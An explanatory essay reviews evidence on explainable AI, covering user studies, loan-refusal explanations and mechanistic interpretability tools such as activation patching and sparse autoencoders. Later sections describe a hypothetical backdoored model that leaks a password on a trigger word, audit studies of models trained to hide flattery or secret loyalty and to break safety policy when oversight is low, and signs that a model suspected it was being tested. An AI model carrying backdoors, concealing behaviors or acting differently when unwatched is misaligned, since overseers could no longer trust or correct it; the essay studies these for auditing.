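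Unlike a heat map or a Shapley value, a language model's written reasoning is more text from the same model, and it is not guaranteed to describe how the model reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can be unfaithful. A radiologist can still check the medical argument against the scan, as she would a colleague's, so the text may help her with the patient even if she learns little about the model from it.

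### The average effect is small

The result of a single trial can reflect luck or an unusual task. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people chose between options. People who had AI with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the AI's answer alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

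Even that advantage may be overstated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomization or selective reporting. The advantage was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference, though the estimate for counterfactuals was slightly below zero.

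Haag left out studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what they learn in one condition carries over to the next. Both dermatology trials had that design. Most of the studies he included used post hoc methods, so his result provides little evidence about inherently interpretable models. It also covers only accuracy, but an explanation might save time or help people learn.

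The average could also hide conditions where explanations work well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that participants rarely had a chance to learn when to believe the AI. They re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answer after each case.

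In studies with explanations but no such feedback, the human-AI team did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. With both explanations and feedback, the team did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range was −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. These results fit the idea that people need to see how often an explanation accompanies a wrong answer before they can use it well.

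Berger and colleagues compared studies that differed in many ways besides feedback, and none of the 74 gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Their measure also differs from Haag's. A team can do worse than a very accurate AI working alone and still do better than it would have without explanations. The feedback result is a promising hypothesis that an experiment varying feedback could test directly.

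In medical imaging, the type of explanation may matter more than it does in Haag's average. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several of them, explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts were associated with better decisions as well as better opinions of the system. Feature attributions more often improved only clinicians' opinions. The reviewers call this evidence fragile, and they rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

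### Few researchers test explanations on people

The evidence is thin partly because researchers seldom collect it. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own in 88% of a sample of 25. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which the survey did not cover.

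Existing user studies often have weak designs. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, a position paper that analyzed 607 papers with user studies, found that most lacked a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanation. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the model. Without a placebo comparison, researchers cannot tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or just to its presence.

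People who use the tools are more positive. Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Of these, 44% said the methods had helped significantly and another 32% said moderately. More than half had used them to debug models, the use that the shortcut discoveries best support.

These answers are weak evidence that the explanations were good. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. In the same survey, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Respondents chose methods for ease of use (53%) or popularity (47%) more often than for the rigorous research behind them (29%). User satisfaction is also not enough to show a benefit, since the dermatologists in the 2024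 study gained trust without a clear gain in accuracy.

### Reasons for a refused loan

Unlike a doctor, an applicant for credit cannot decide how much weight the model's answer gets, so the law sets a minimum for what a lender must explain. In the United States, the consumer finance regulator (CFPB) says in its commentary on Regulation B that lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. A failing score is not a sufficient reason, but America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes a passage that lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. A Shapley value is enough to fill in such a form. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which the CFPB has since archived, told lenders that use AI not to pick inaccurate reasons from the regulator's sample checklist. Changes to Regulation B took effect on July 21,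 2026, but none of the three that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns refusal notices. EU companies owe people more. Wachter and colleagues had found no binding right to explanation in the GDPR, but in February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of automated decisions. In that case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), companies must describe the procedure they actually applied so that the person can understand which data they used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual does.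 That helps someone to challenge a decision, but it may not show them a practical way to get the loan. An applicant who learns that £45,000 would have been enough may have no means of earning it. If she changes jobs to earn it, she shortens her time with her employer, which the model may count against her, and the lender may have retrained the model before she applies again.

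## Does mechanistic interpretability repeat the same failures?

Heat maps, Shapley values and counterfactuals relate a model's inputs to its output without showing how the model gets from one to the other. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out the steps in between, mostly in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, counts work as mechanistic interpretability only if it studies the network's internal activity or weights and tests claims about cause and effect by changing something inside the network. This definition excludes SHAP, LIME and saliency maps. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify research differently, including sparse autoencoders among the explanation methods they criticize but exempting research whose main goal is scientific understanding.

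### Changing the network from the inside

The numbers that a network computes between its input and its output are its activations. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the network into another. Barez and colleagues imagine a language model with a planted fault. When a secret trigger word comes before "The default admin password is", the model completes the sentence with the real password. To find where the network stores this link, researchers take four steps:

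1. They run the model on the prompt and save the activations at every layer.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt and run the model again, so that it no longer predicts the password.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activations at one layer and measure how far the password's score recovers.
4. They do the same at every other layer. The layer that restores most of the score is the likeliest place for the link.

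They can then edit that layer's weights and check whether the model still reveals the password.

Patching gives stronger evidence than a heat map, which can look right even if it barely depends on the network. Restoring activations that the network doesn't use would leave the score unchanged. Patching has this advantage because it is an experiment, but researchers can also experiment on inputs, as the horse team did when it cut out the tag. A successful patch shows where something important happens but not what the activations mean, and another part of the network may be able to do the same job. Barez and colleagues warn that finding and testing a mechanism may not be enough to control the behavior reliably.

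### Where labeled features come from

To describe what activations mean, researchers need units they can name. Single neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into units that are easier to name.

The autoencoder takes the list of activations at one place in the model, *h*, and converts it into a much longer list, *z*, in which most entries are zero. Each entry has its own fixed pattern of activations. The autoencoder multiplies each pattern by its entry and adds up the results to rebuild the original list, which gives *D(z)*. Training minimizes the average of

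$$\lVert h-D(z)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

over a large body of text. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Researchers call each entry a feature. Here the word means a pattern inside the model, whereas in a credit model it means an input such as income.

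Training doesn't name the features, so researchers collect the passages in which a feature is most active, and a person or a language model describes what they have in common. With image models, researchers can also search for the picture that makes a unit most active, a technique called feature visualization. Both methods base the label on extreme cases, so it may not fit ordinary ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, conceded in a plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that tools like sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves".

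### Explanations that change when the model doesn't

A feature's label can be wrong about when the feature is active. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that stays inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" is active instead. Anyone who used the first feature to detect words that start with S would miss such cases without knowing it.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance, because its training starts from random numbers. When researchers repeat the training on the same data with different starting numbers, often fewer than half of the features reappear. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. A loan applicant may get a different main reason after the lender retrains its model, but an autoencoder's features can differ even when the model being explained is exactly the same.

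Barez and colleagues, citing Heap and others, add that many features may be illusory or have no effect on the model's behavior. A sensible label can't rule this out, so researchers have to switch the feature off to see whether the labeled concept disappears from the output, switch it on alone to see whether the concept appears, and check that other concepts don't change.

Even a good set of features can leave out much of a model's computation. Researchers replaced part of every layer in an 18-layer language model with a component related to the sparse autoencoder. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can add corrections at each layer to make the two match exactly on a given prompt, but those corrections represent the computation that the features don't explain. Rudin objected to explanations that disagree with the model 10%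 of the time, and without corrections this substitute disagrees about half the time. Claims about a single feature can still hold if an intervention confirms them.

### Two algorithms in one tiny network

Even if an explanation passes all the causal tests, other explanations may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

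A program can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms against a neural network and found that both matched it perfectly. When they changed an intermediate value in either algorithm and made the corresponding change in the network, the outputs always agreed. Each algorithm also matched the network in several places.

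They then worked in the other direction, starting with parts of the network and asking what each one computed. Many different parts reproduced the whole network's behavior without error, and a single part could have several valid interpretations.

The result refutes the assumption that the field's causal tests lead to a unique explanation. It doesn't show how many competing explanations would pass those tests in a large language model, where nobody can list all the candidates. A bigger network has more places where a wrong explanation could fit, but also more behavior that could show it is wrong. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the network, which means judging explanations by their usefulness rather than their faithfulness.

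Work on larger puzzles has had a similar history. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2023 one team explained the algorithm networks had learned for group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team called the explanation incomplete in 2024 and proposed another, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete. Scientists revise theories all the time, but incomplete explanations are a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe because researchers found no mechanism for deception, since the mechanism may be in a part they didn't examine or understand.

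### Could auditors just question the model?

Barez and colleagues criticize their own field for often judging explanations by whether they seem plausible. They also call the idea that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". Training one kind of feature-finding tool on a language model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. Whether the tools justify that computing time depends on how much they help an auditor who can already question the model.

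In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could find hidden behaviors in 56 language models. They had trained each model to have one, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess it. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. It found the behavior in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% using a helper model that wrote varied texts for the target model to continue.

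The three best tools all worked without access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and sparse autoencoders added little on any type of model. The weak results may be partly due to the agent, which sometimes failed to use good evidence it had.

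A tool that examines a model's internals can look more useful than it is if the model would have revealed the same information when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models that followed hidden rules, such as breaking a safety policy when oversight is low and logging is off. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false rule, and some had no training in explaining themselves. Two language models then saw ten of a small model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict that model's other decisions.

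When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how features affect one another, gave no reliable benefit. The saliency maps of 2013 also used gradients, so an old idea from explainable AI did better here than the newer mechanistic tools. The rules were short and artificial, but Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that do poorly on them are unlikely to work in real audits.

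Planted behaviors may also differ from those that arise by themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore collected behaviors that nobody had planted. One language model gave the range of a function's return values as 2 to 9, when it was actually 2 to 11. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this error from 26 of 30 answers to 1.

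The researchers asked AI agents to predict whether such edits would change a model's behavior. Agents that could also use a tool for reading activations did no better than agents that saw only the conversation. This was true of all three tools tested, which were sparse autoencoders and two tools that members of the team had helped develop. The tools usually detected both the concept in the edit and the behavior, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool's output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the model's behavior. Shapley values have much the same limitation for a loan applicant, who sees the factors and the decision but learns little about how one led to the other.

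Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents intervene on the model, because an intervention could have revealed the answer. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations, but it doesn't test activation patching. Results can also depend on how many activations a tool is given. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a task in which a tool had to explain why a model was about to reverse its reasoning. The tool's score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with activations from only the last token (a word or part of a word) to 2.10 with the last 50 tokens. The higher score beat the one obtained by asking the model the same question with the full text.

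### Looking inside Claude before its release

The best evidence of practical use comes from audits at AI companies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. One copy of the model turns activations into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't require the description to be true.

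Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, which led the auditors to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The auditors could have found the same fault by searching the training data for mismatched languages, but the descriptions gave them a reason to look.

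The researchers also tested the descriptions by using them to change the model's output. Given the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at that point. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change succeeded only about half the time, so the description had captured something the model used, but not its whole plan.

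Other descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, even though it hadn't written this. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, this happened on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark. Nobody can check such a suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions were more common in tests than in real conversations, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were right. But some descriptions contain falsehoods, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in a passage about his dynasty. The auditors therefore look for themes that recur across several words and confirm them by other methods.

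In a separate test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents without it. Yet it was one of the three tools that gave no benefit in Karvonen and colleagues' test. Agents had to come up with a hypothesis in the first test, but were given one to judge in the second. The tool may be more useful for finding hypotheses than for checking them.

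### Control without a full explanation

Researchers can sometimes fix a fault that they only partly understand. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that operated websites by choosing from a list of possible actions. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were invented, meaning they were not on the list. A simple classifier using the model's activations could often predict an invented action before the model began to write. Shifting the activations along the direction the classifier had learned corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones, or about six corrections for each action spoiled.

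They could not find a compact mechanism behind the fault. Adjusting the components that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the benefit of the more successful method. Ordinary software could catch every invented action by comparing it with the list, though it could not determine what the model should do instead.

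Some researchers still want complete explanations for reasons beyond safety. Barez and colleagues defend curiosity as a reason to study networks, and note that a model trained on chess may have found ideas its developers never anticipated. A poor result in an audit doesn't count against research done for that reason.

Anthropic's interpretability team, by contrast, has shifted from trying to explain networks fully to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If later models write out even less, auditors who rely on transcripts will have less evidence, and tools that read activations could gain an advantage they lacked in most of the 2026 comparisons.
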